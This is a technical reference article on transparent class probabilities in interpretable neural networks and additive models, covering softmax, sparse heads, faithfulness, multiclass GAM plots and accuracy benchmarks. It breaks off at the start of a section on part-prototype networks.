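# Transparent class probabilities in neural networks that are interpretable by design

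## What a class probability is and what would make it transparent

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by species of bird or loan applications by whether they are likely to end in default. Most classifiers for images and text today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They usually give each class a number between 0 and 1, called the class probability, instead of only naming one class. For one photograph, a network might give 0.67 to "cardinal", 0.24 to "tanager" and 0.09 to "finch".

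A person who has to act on the 0.67 may want to know where it came from. With an ordinary network, nobody can tell them much, because the calculation involves millions of multiplications and seeing every one of them does not help. Such a network is therefore called a black-box model. Some researchers have instead built networks that are interpretable by design, in which the calculation behind the prediction also serves as its explanation. One kind learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the values read from those curves. Another compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. A third detects named properties, such as a red beak, and classifies from those alone. For all such networks, we need to ask whether a person can really follow the calculation of the number from start to finish, and whether the interpretable design makes the network less accurate.

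### From features to probabilities

A classification network has two parts. The backbone, a large network often pretrained on other data, turns the input into a list of numbers called features. The classification head, usually a single small layer, turns the features into a score for each class. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) call these parts a "deep feature extractor" and a linear "decision layer".

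The head holds one weight for every pairing of a feature with a class. For a given class it multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products, and adds a constant:

logit = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the features, the w's are that class's weights, b is the constant, and the resulting score is called the logit. Suppose a network has only two features, with values 2 and 1 for the photograph above, and all its constants are zero. If the weights for "cardinal" are 1.5 and −1, its logit is 3 − 1 = 2. Weights of 0 and 1 give "tanager" a logit of 1, and weights of 0.5 and −1 give "finch" a logit of 0.

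A logit is not yet a probability, since it can be negative or greater than 1, as Qin and Kim (2019), in *Softmax Is Not an Artificial Trick*, point out. The usual remedy is the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They total 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

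Since every class shares the same total, no logit determines a probability by itself. If the tanager's logit rose from 1 to 3, the cardinal's probability would drop from 0.67 to 0.26, even though its own logit stayed the same. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. This property causes problems for additive models.

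The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)), converts each logit to a probability separately. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 it gives 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. These add up to more than 2, which is possible because each is the probability of a yes to a separate yes-or-no question. A sigmoid is suitable for detecting diseases in a chest X-ray, which may show several at once, and a softmax for identifying the species of a bird, which belongs to only one.

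Training sets the weights. For each labelled example, the usual procedure computes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The toy network's penalty is 0.41 if the bird is a cardinal and 2.41 if it is a finch. Training then adjusts the weights, very often in the backbone as well as the head, to reduce the penalty over many examples. The penalty does not depend on whether individual features mean anything to a person.

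### An exact sum that explains little

The head of almost every neural classifier thus already provides an exact breakdown of each logit, which is the sum of a constant and one product per feature. In the toy network, the cardinal's logit of 2 is the sum of 3 from one feature and −1 from the other. If transparency required only this breakdown, almost every neural classifier would already be transparent.

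Real heads are larger. ResNet-50, a standard image network, passes 2,048 features to its head, and ImageNet, the photo collection on which researchers commonly train it, has 1,000 classes, so the head holds about two million weights. Reading only the largest terms can mislead, as Wong and colleagues found with BERT, a language model that they used to sort sentences into positive and negative. The classifier was right 91.5% of the time with all its features, 53.1% with only the five features of greatest weight, which is barely better than chance, and 91.3% with all but those five. A reader who studied only the five heaviest terms would have studied features the classifier hardly needed. They could also have drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because the second most prominent feature for "positive" responded to words with a negative meaning.

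Wong and colleagues showed annotators pictures of what five features respond to, along with those features' weights for an unnamed class, and asked which of three images the network would rate highest for that class. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. With an ordinary head, annotators were right 35.6% of the time. With a sparse head, which uses only about 20 to 30 features per class on ImageNet, they were right 63% of the time. The network was slightly less accurate with the sparse head (72.2% against 74.0%).

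The comparison favours the sparse head slightly more than it appears to. Five features make up a much smaller share of a sum with 2,048 terms than of one with 25, so the annotators who saw the ordinary head had less information, whatever the features meant. Shortening the sum still clearly helped, but people were wrong more than a third of the time even with the sparse head. Shortening the sum also didn't show what each remaining feature represents. The pictures that the annotators saw came from separate visualisation tools, and the network itself doesn't name the features it adds up.

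Many units in a trained network are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so often no single name would fit a unit. Gupta and Kumar (2025) looked for such units in ResNet-50 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. For each channel in two late blocks, they collected the 50 image patches that excited it most. They then used CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to check whether the patches fell into distinct groups and whether the groups matched different classes and different words. Channels in the last block, whose averages are the features that the head adds up, scored markedly higher on the resulting polysemanticity index than channels in the block before. Pasting a patch from one of the groups into an image raised the channel's activity more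 than pasting in a random patch did.

One of their three measures looks doubtful. They rotated all the patches' coordinates together to estimate how much grouping would arise by chance, but a common rotation preserves every distance between patches, so it cannot show what an ungrouped set would look like. The remaining evidence for the finding is the match with classes and words and the patch experiment. Both results are what one would expect from the theory of superposition, which Gupta and Kumar also cite. According to this theory, a network that has to make more distinctions than it has units stores them as overlapping patterns, so each unit takes part in several.

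Even QPM, an image classifier designed for interpretability with a small set of features for each class, has polysemantic features, as *QPM* (2025) acknowledges. The paper hypothesizes that a feature may have one meaning among similar classes, such as the various cowbirds, and a different meaning among less similar birds. If so, a person could rely on the first meaning when comparing two cowbirds, but could not assume that it also applies to crows.

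### Probabilities straight from counts

*Probability Series Expansion Classifier that is Interpretable by Design* (Agarwal and Hudson, 2017) describes a classifier that is built only from counts in the training data and whose parts need no decoding. It is not a neural network and has no logits or softmax.

Agarwal and Hudson give the example of guessing the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes in 1984. Ideally, one would find all the members who voted the same way on all 16 and calculate what share of them were Republicans, but there will be few such members or none. Shares are easy to count for larger groups: the whole House, those who voted yes on a freeze of physicians' fees, or those who voted yes on the freeze and no on the MX missile. Combining these shares into one figure is difficult, and Agarwal and Hudson concede that no good method follows from first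 principles.

Agarwal and Hudson refine the plain average of the 16 single-vote shares level by level, with each level correcting the ones before. They replace the share for the fee freeze with an average over pairs, each combining the freeze with one of the other votes. They then replace the share for each pair with an average over the triples that contain it, and so on. The calculation begins with the largest combinations and works back to the single votes. Because the number of combinations grows so quickly, their tests kept all single votes and all pairs, but only the six triples that best separated the classes for each pair and the six best quadruples for each triple.

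The averages weight each share P by 1/(P(1 − P)), so shares near 0 or 1, which are close to decisive, count for more. A share of 50% has weight 4, while one of 95% has weight 21. Another factor grows with the square root of the number of training examples behind the share, up to a ceiling. When there are too few examples to overcome noise, the estimate relies more on the simpler combination one level up. An optional factor for combinations that shift the estimate a lot raised accuracy on some datasets but not on others.

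The gain in transparency is easiest to see in a case the classifier got wrong. It gave a Democratic member a 70% probability of being a Republican. Agarwal and Hudson print the estimate and the weight for each of the 16 votes, so readers can multiply each estimate by its weight to see how the votes produced the 70%.

| Vote | Estimated probability of Republican | Weight | Contribution (percentage points) |
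|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration: yes | 95% | 17% | 16.2 |
| Physician fee freeze: yes | 94% | 16% | 15.0 |
| Export Administration Act, South Africa: no | 94% | 14% | 13.2 |
| Budget resolution: yes | 14% | 8% | 1.1 |
| Synfuels corporation cutback: yes | 23% | 8% | 1.8 |
| Education spending: no | 21% | 6% | 1.3 |
| The ten other votes together | 68% on average | 31% | 21.2 |
| Total | | 100% | 69.8 |

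The total matches the stated 70% up to rounding. A reader can also examine the combinations beneath the single votes. The combination with the most weight, 12.5%, is a yes on immigration, a yes on the fee freeze and a no on the South Africa bill. In the training data, 16 members voted that way, all Republicans. The next combination, with 7%, leaves out the fee freeze vote and also covers 16 members, all Republicans, so they must be the same 16 people. Nearly a fifth of the weight therefore rests on one small group that the classifier has counted twice. A reader with no training in machine learning could spot this and object to it, but could not do so from a list of 2,048 unnamed products.

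Agarwal and Hudson compared the accuracy of their series classifier with that of random forests, which pool the outputs of many decision trees. Both reached 96.8% on the congressional votes and 85.0% on heart scans. The series classifier was ahead on gene sequences from the bacterium E. coli (95.3% against 94.3%) and behind on lymph-node diagnoses (86.4% against 87.2%). The datasets are small, and the reported figures are the best results from the same cross-validation used to choose the settings, which tends to overstate accuracy. Still, they are fair historical evidence that a readable method could be about as accurate as an unreadable one on tables of yes-or-no facts.

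The approach does not work for photographs. Its inputs must be meaningful categories, and the same combinations of them must recur often in the training data. A single pixel has no such meaning, and large combinations of pixels hardly ever repeat. In practice, a neural network has to find the meaningful properties of images and text before any counting can start.

### Explanations after the fact and explanations by design

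There are two ways to explain a neural network's output. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map over an image's pixels or a simpler model that imitates the network, comes from a separate method applied after training. A network that is interpretable by design produces its prediction and its explanation in the same calculation. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list several other names for this approach, including "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserve "interpretable by design" for networks with structural constraints, such as having few active connections, and put networks that work through predefined human concepts in a separate class. The term more commonly covers both kinds of network.

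The two approaches differ in faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words whenever the prediction is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that mark words and would make better decisions with them, even though the maps are unrelated to how the classifier works.

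An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well and still be unfaithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the fitted model used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in such data, so a model that uses race can closely approximate the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin argues that it is quite possible that COMPAS makes no use of race beyond those correlations. The fitted model cannot show whether it does, because it describes a pattern in the outputs and not the calculation that produced them.

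Rudin also argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the black box unnecessary. Any separate explanation worth having must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that explanations that simplify cannot be perfectly faithful, and conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, since an explanation may be reliable for one task or region of inputs and not for another. Some practical evidence supports Rudin. Barez and colleagues report that different methods of attributing a prediction to parts of the input can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, which makes it doubtful that they describe the model.

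Jacovi and Goldberg want proof of developers' claim that models that are interpretable by design avoid the gap between model and explanation. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a network draws on each word of a text, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they explain the output at all. A more general reason for caution is that a readable head faithfully explains only the last step, not what the backbone does before it. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about networks that compare an input with stored prototypes. It argues that such a network is "partially interpretable" at best, because the comparison happens among the outputs of a deep backbone and nobody can say why the backbone places two inputs close together.

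### Four tests

Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve, since even the two million weights in an ordinary network's head are a perfectly faithful account of the sum it computes. The four tests below were put together for this reference. Each has roots in the literature, but no source sets them out together.

*The contributions listed in an explanation should add up exactly to the model's output*, with no remainder or hidden correction. The congressional example passes this test for the probability itself, but an ordinary head passes only for the logit, because the softmax then brings in all the other classes. The test guards against explanations that leave something out, but on its own it is easy to pass. Ji and colleagues warn that when a network is trained to output explicit contributions, those contributions may reflect chance correlations or tangled interactions between features.

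*A person can understand the parts.* This is close to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls decomposability: each input, parameter and step of the calculation has an intuitive explanation. The inputs must be readable, which rules out the unnamed features of a backbone. The criterion is still in use, for instance in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since nobody can follow a large enough one, and Rudin cites the finding from psychology that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. A weight can also be easy to misread even when its input has a clear name. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

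*The explanation holds across classes.* A softmax probability depends on how a class's score compares with the others, so an explanation of why the cardinal got 0.67 should differ from an explanation of why the finch got 0.09, and the two together should show why the cardinal got more. In an example from Rudin, heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same. They show where in the image the network gets its information, but not what it does with it. Rudin complains that researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, which hides this problem.

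*The number is the probability of an event that can be named.* A softmax makes any set of scores look like probabilities. Saralajew and colleagues object that when the weights in a head are unconstrained, the scores have no bounds or common scale, and it is unclear what a high score means. They instead define the output as the probability that the parts a class calls for agree with the parts the network detects in the input. Agarwal and Hudson's series classifier meets this condition only in part. Every share it starts from has a plain meaning, such as the proportion of Republicans among members who voted a certain way, but the final figure is a weighted average of these shares, with weights that the designers chose because they worked. With more than two classes, the weights differ from class to class, and the figures need not sum to 1.

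A class probability could pass all four tests and still be wrong, because the tests don't cover calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) treats calibration as a match between confidence and accuracy. About 80% of the predictions that a well-calibrated classifier makes with 80% confidence are correct.

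## Additive models, where a rising score can mean a falling probability

The head of an ordinary network computes an exact sum of unreadable terms. An additive model also computes a sum, but each term depends on a single named input, such as a patient's age. Like the classifier built from counts, it suits tabular data but not photographs.

### One curve for each feature

Statisticians call these models generalized additive models, or GAMs. In this field a "feature" is a column of the table, not an output of a backbone. For a yes-or-no question, a GAM computes the logit as

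logit = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The x's are one case's feature values, b is a constant, and each f is a curve called a shape function. A sigmoid turns the total into a probability. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. To explain a prediction, a reader finds the case's value on the horizontal axis of each plot, reads the curve's height there, and adds up the heights.

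Traditional GAMs use splines, which are smooth curves joined from short polynomial pieces. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from decision trees instead. It cycles through the features, and for each one it fits small trees to the remaining errors using only that feature, then adds a small fraction of their output to the feature's curve. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) extended the EBM to more than two classes, using trees with three leaves and up to 5,000 rounds.

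*EVINAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) describes the neural additive model, which learns each curve with a separate neural network. Each network takes one number and outputs one number, so a plot of its output against its input shows everything it does, even though its weights are as hard to read as those of any other neural network.

With two classes, the predicted probability rises wherever a feature's curve rises, whatever the other features are, because the sigmoid increases with the logit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. Its curve for age is low and flat from 18 to 50, then climbs slowly until 67 and quickly until 90. It also has a small jump at 67, soon after the usual retirement age, another jump at 85 and a drop at about 100. A doctor can read each rise or drop as a change in predicted risk, and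 can ask whether the jump at 67 comes from retirement or from some other variable missing from the data.

The size of an effect is harder to read than its direction, because the heights are in logits. Adding 1 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but one of 0.95 only to 0.98. In both cases it multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Contributions therefore add up exactly to the logit, but not to the probability.

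### Why three classes break the reading

With more than two classes, a GAM has a separate curve for every pairing of a feature with a class. A class's logit is the sum of its curves' values, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that GAMs do not handle multiclass problems naturally, and a small example shows why. Suppose the logits of classes A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and a change in one feature adds 1 to A's logit, 3 to B's and nothing to C's.

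| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Change in logit | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | +1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | +3 | 4 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

A's probability falls by more than half even though its curve rises, and C's falls almost to zero even though its curve is flat. Someone who looked only at A's plot would wrongly conclude that the change in the feature made A more likely.

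Under softmax, a class becomes more probable exactly when the exponential of its score change exceeds the average of these exponentials over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, that average is 6.81 and the exponential of A's score change is 2.72. A's probability is therefore multiplied by 2.72/6.81, or 0.40, and falls from 0.67 to 0.27.

Because the weights are the current probabilities, the answer also depends on all the other features. In another case, where the logits start at 2, −3 and 0, the same change in the same feature raises A's probability from 0.88 to 0.91, because B starts too far behind for its gain of 3 to matter much. The same change can therefore raise A's probability in one case and lower it in another, so no single curve for A could show the correct direction for both.

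### Many plots for one model

There is a further difficulty, which follows from the fact that adding the same amount to every logit leaves a softmax unchanged. In a GAM, that amount can vary with the value of a feature. Pick a feature, take any function g of it, and add g to that feature's curve for every class. Each logit F then becomes F + g, and the probability of class k becomes

exp(Fₖ + g) / Σ exp(Fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(Fₖ) / (exp(g) Σ exp(Fⱼ)) = exp(Fₖ) / Σ exp(Fⱼ)

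where the sums run over all the classes. The factor exp(g) cancels, so every prediction stays exactly as it was. Nothing in the proof restricts g, which can rise, fall, oscillate or jump.

In the table above, the changes for A, B and C were +1, +3 and 0. Adding 1 to each gives +2, +4 and +1, so all three curves rise. Subtracting 3 instead gives −2, 0 and −3, so none of them rises. Zhang and colleagues drew six such plots for a toy model with one feature and three classes. In one plot all the curves rise, in another they all fall, and in another they oscillate. All six plots represent identical predictions, with A's probability rising steadily and B's and C's falling steadily.

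The training data cannot determine which plot is right, because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities. Each plot adds up exactly to logits that produce the model's output, so each faithfully describes a calculation that gives those probabilities. A plot can still lead a careful reader to a false conclusion about every class.

A two-class model with a sigmoid doesn't have this problem because it has only one logit, so there is no second curve to shift along with the first. Rewriting it as a softmax over two classes adds a second curve, and the two can then shift together without changing the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by giving half of the original curve to one class and the negative of that half to the other, so the curve for death rises exactly where the curve for survival falls.

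Even with two classes, the choice of training algorithm adds another kind of uncertainty. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several algorithms for fitting GAMs and found that they can learn different or even contradictory models that are equally accurate. Redrawing these models cannot make them agree, because their predictions differ. Algorithms that used only a few features sometimes missed patterns in the data and treated rare groups unfairly. Chang and colleagues judged GAMs built from trees the most trustworthy.

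### Choosing which plot to show

Since many plots describe the same model, one can look for the plot least likely to mislead. Zhang and colleagues propose two conditions, which they call axioms, for plots that people will read one curve at a time.

The *axiom of monotonicity* is about direction. Take all the cases that share a particular value of a feature. For each of them, work out how fast the logarithm of a class's probability changes as the feature increases, and average the results. The class's curve must not slope the opposite way from this average:

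(slope of the curve) × (average slope of the log probability) ≥ 0

This must hold for every feature, every value and every class. Where a curve jumps, or a feature has separate categories, the difference between neighbouring values replaces the slope.

The *axiom of smoothness* selects, from all the equivalent plots, the one whose curves vary least in total, measured by the squares of their slopes and jumps. People notice breaks in an otherwise smooth curve and look for causes, as with the jump in pneumonia risk at 67. A badly chosen g could add breaks to every curve without any matching jump in the predictions.

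Their method, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability, takes a trained model and finds a suitable g for each feature. At each value of the feature it works as follows:

1. For each class, average the slope of the log probability over the training cases with that value. This sorts the classes into rising and falling ones.
2. Find the average slope of the original curves across all the classes, and subtract it from each. Of all the amounts one could subtract, this one makes the sum of the squared slopes smallest.
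3. Check the directions. If a rising class now has a falling curve, or a falling class a rising one, adjust the common amount just enough to make the worst offender level.
4. After doing this for every value, add up the adjustments from left to right to obtain g, and add g to every class's curve.

In the example with changes of 1, 3 and 0, the average is 4/3. Subtracting it leaves −1/3 for A, 5/3 for B and −4/3 for C, which agrees with the table, where A and C lose probability and B gains it. The third step matters when one class dominates. Suppose the slopes are again 1, 3 and 0, but every case with this value has probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. A's log probability rises slightly, at a rate of 1 − (0.90 × 1 + 0.02 × 3) = 0.04. Subtracting 4/3 would make A's curve fall, so the method subtracts 1 instead, which leaves slopes of 0, 2 and −1.

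There is always a common amount that gets every direction right. In any single case, classes whose logits grow more also have larger proportional gains in probability, so ordering the classes by the slopes of their curves also orders them by how fast their log probabilities rise. The classes with falling probabilities therefore come before those with rising ones, and the method chooses the common amount so that zero slope lies between the two groups.

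The post-processed curves are still only averages, so A's curve can rise even when a higher value of the feature would make A less likely for a particular patient. They also average log probabilities, so they measure proportional changes. If a class's probability goes from 0.01 to 0.012 in half of the cases and from 0.50 to 0.45 in the other half, its average probability falls but its average log probability rises, so its curve may rise too. To explain one person's probability, a reader still has to add up the logit contributions for each class and apply the softmax.

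### Causes of infant death

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on records of the nearly four million live births in the United States in 2011. The model sorted the infants into 12 classes: alive, each of the ten leading causes of death, and death from any other cause. More than 99% of the infants belonged to the "alive" class.

The usual way to plot such a model is to choose a base class, in this case "alive", and subtract its curve from all the others, so that the base class becomes a flat line at zero. This is another choice of g and doesn't change any predictions. In the plots, all 11 curves for death fell as birth weight rose from zero to 3,000 grams. They also fell as the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, rose from 0 to 9. Low weight and a low score seemed to raise the risk of nearly every cause of death. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked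 "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death".

After post-processing, the predicted risks followed different patterns for different causes of death. The smallest babies had a higher predicted risk of dying from complications of preterm birth, respiratory distress or bacterial sepsis, among other causes. Their risk of sudden unexpected death was only slightly higher than that of heavier babies, and their risk of dying in an accident was lower. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at a birth weight of about 1.5 kilograms and fell at lower weights. Medical experts confirmed these patterns for birth weight. A low Apgar score went with a higher risk from preterm complications and sepsis, but the risks from respiratory distress, circulatory problems and haemorrhage peaked at scores of 3 to 4.

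None of this was visible in the plot relative to "alive", because each of its curves shows the probability of one cause of death divided by the probability of survival. Suppose a heavy baby has a 0.99 probability of survival and a 0.0003 probability of a fatal accident, while a very light baby has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.0002. The accident is less likely for the light baby, but its ratio to survival is higher, at 0.00033 instead of 0.00030, so the curve for accidents rises as weight falls, along with all the others. The plot correctly shows how likely each cause of death is compared with survival, but readers took it to show how likely each one is on its own.

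Even the better plots need careful reading. The predicted risk of accidents is lower for the smallest babies because many of them die of something else first and the probabilities of the 12 outcomes must sum to 1, not because low weight protects them from accidents. With 85 features and 12 classes, there are also 1,020 curves to read. The evidence that the new plots are clearer is the experts' reactions and the plots' agreement with known medicine. There was no controlled test of how well people understood either version.

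### Accuracy on tables of data

The post-processing method leaves every prediction unchanged, so it cannot make a model less accurate, but restricting a model to additive curves can. Zhang and colleagues compared their multiclass EBM with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many decision trees that can each use several features, and with logistic regression, which is a GAM with straight lines. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions in each class, averaged over the classes. In the infant death data, they kept only 1% of the surviving infants.

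| Dataset | Classes | Features | Additive model | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless | 11 | 48 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.832 |
| Shuttle | 7 | 9 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.617 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 39 | 0.428 | 0.447 | 0.387 |
| Infant mortality | 12 | 85 | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.213 |
| Covertype | 7 | 12 | 0.538 | 0.938 | 0.356 |

These results are from 2019, but they show how much the gap between the additive model and boosted trees depends on the dataset. The additive model was almost as accurate as the boosted trees on Sensorless, but 40 percentage points less accurate on Covertype. The probabilities differed more than the accuracies. The additive model's cross-entropy loss on Sensorless was 0.017, nearly three times the boosted trees' 0.006, and on Covertype it was 0.608 against 0.087. Zhang and colleagues write that their model beat an older spline-based package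 on every dataset, but in their own results the splines scored higher on Shuttle, at 0.998.

Missing interactions between features probably explain much of the loss on Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map data such as elevation and soil. A GAM gives a particular soil the same contribution at every elevation, whereas a decision tree can split on elevation first and then on soil, so the effect of soil can differ between high and low ground.

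The limitation is easy to prove for a small case. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 and the answer is yes only when they are equal. An additive model would need positive totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But each of these two pairs uses every curve value exactly once, so both pairs of totals have the same sum, which would have to be positive and negative at once. Zhang and colleagues did not refit Covertype with interactions, so their comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from this limitation.

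Many newer additive models include terms for some or all pairs of features, and each term can be plotted as a surface. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) used 300 datasets to test a model with spline curves and a surface for every pair. It ranked 7th of 32 methods in both binary and multiclass classification, and 11th of 29 in regression. Versions without the pairs did worse, and early experiments with triples brought no significant improvement.

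They also tested their model on cases from a region that the training data leave out. On 22 datasets it lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used version of boosted trees, did. All 22 involved predicting quantities, so it is uncertain whether the same would be true for class probabilities.

The EBM does less well in TabArena, a benchmark that researchers keep updating with new methods. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a method with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of comparisons, and that a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. For problems with more than two classes, the method with the lower cross-entropy loss wins, so the quality of the probabilities affects the ratings. The ratings below come from *TabArena* (2025) and from *TabAbax* (2026), which reports on a competing method and reproduces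 the October 2026 leaderboard. The last column shows how much, on average, the best method on each dataset reduced the error of the method in that row.

| Method | Elo, 2025 | Elo, October 2026 | Reduction by the best method, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1292 | 1254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | 1446 | 1359 | 17.8% |
| CatBoost | 1489 | 1400 | 16.7% |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 1411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | not yet listed | 1957 | 4.4% |

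XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM are all boosted trees. Ratings from the two dates are not comparable, because the field of competitors changed. In October 2026, LightGBM led the EBM by 156 points, so it should beat the EBM about 71% of the time. But Elo counts only wins, not their margins, and the last column suggests that the margins were modest.

The overall rating also includes 13 regression datasets, on which the EBM did especially badly. On the 38 classification datasets alone, the average ranks in *TabAbax* work out to about 52nd of 99 for the EBM and 40th for LightGBM. Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a large network trained in advance to make predictions for new tables. It leads the EBM by 703 rating points, which implies a win rate of about 98%.

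Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 published papers covering 430 datasets and found no consistent advantage for either GAMs or neural networks. GAMs were particularly competitive on smaller datasets. These results don't contradict the leaderboard, because the review compared GAMs with the neural networks that applied researchers had used, not with boosted trees or the newest foundation models. An analyst with a small table may lose little accuracy by using a GAM, but the best black-box models were well ahead on the benchmark in late 2026.

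Adding pairs improves accuracy but gives people more to inspect. A model with 48 features and 11 classes, the size of Sensorless, has 528 curves. A surface for every pair would add 12,408 plots. Individual surfaces can also be hard to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces learned by EBMs and similar models have contours too irregular for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape, and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard GAMs on six datasets and close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their own surfaces had steep structure in regions with no data.

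### Questions that the curves do not answer

People want more from an explanation than the contributions to one prediction. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) studied how much computation such questions need for additive models (splines, neural additive models and EBMs). They found that some questions are easy and others are intractable in the worst case.

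One of the easier questions is which features are enough to guarantee a decision, whatever values the others take. For example, a model might approve a loan when its total is at least zero. Its constant is −2, and for one applicant income contributes 3, savings 1 and time in the current job 0.5, for a total of 2.5. The lowest possible contributions are −1 for income and 0 for each of the others, so income could lower the total by 4, savings by 1 and time in the job by 0.5. Fixing income first, because it has the largest possible drop, gives a worst possible total of 3 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 1, so income alone guarantees approval. Because the terms do not interact, one can rank the features by their possible drops without trying every combination.

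The procedure needs the lowest and highest point of each curve. If each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, such as age bands, a computer can check them all, so the procedure is fast for every kind of GAM. For splines it is fast even when the values are continuous. For neural additive models and EBMs with continuous inputs, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest guarantee, or the smallest set of features whose change could reverse the decision, is at least as hard as a large group of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. A person can estimate a curve's lowest point from a plot, but if the plot is drawn from a limited number of points, the curve may go lower between them.

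Shapley values are a popular way to divide a model's output among its features, by averaging what each feature adds over all possible sets of the other features. For the raw total of a GAM with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is just the height of its curve minus the curve's average height. For the yes-or-no decision, the calculation is intractable in the worst case for every kind of GAM that Bassan and colleagues studied, including those with splines. Applying a threshold to the total breaks the additivity, so one may have to count how many combinations of feature values fall on each side of the threshold. Forty yes-or-no features have about a trillion combinations. Bassan and colleagues did not analyse probabilities from a sigmoid or softmax, but these functions break the additivity too.

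A feature whose curve rises and falls may still never change a decision, because the other contributions never bring the total close enough to the threshold. Checking whether a feature can change a decision is intractable in the worst case for all three kinds of GAM when the features have discrete values, even though the curve is visible.

These results only partly weaken the claim that additive models are transparent. When each feature has a small fixed set of values, several questions that are intractable for ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles are easy for their additive counterparts. With continuous inputs, most of that advantage disappears. Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing continuous features into bands, which many GAM packages already do, and rounding the model's weights, which makes some of the counting problems manageable. Their proofs also concern the worst case as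 models grow. A model with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, so a computer can answer any of these questions about it by trying them all.

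## Part-prototype networks, which score a class by its resemblance to stored image parts

Part-prototype networks add up terms, as additive models do, but they work on photographs. Each term measures how closely part of a new picture resembles part of a training picture, such as the head of a particular cardinal. A reader can compare the two parts and see how many points the resemblance added to a class's score.

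Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* and tested it on two photograph collections that are still standard tests for part-prototype networks: CUB, which covers 200 bird species, and Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models. Most later part-prototype networks build on ProtoPNet's design.

### The path through ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet's backbone is an ordinary image network. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a list of 128, 256 or 512 features for each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so the bird network has 2,000. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

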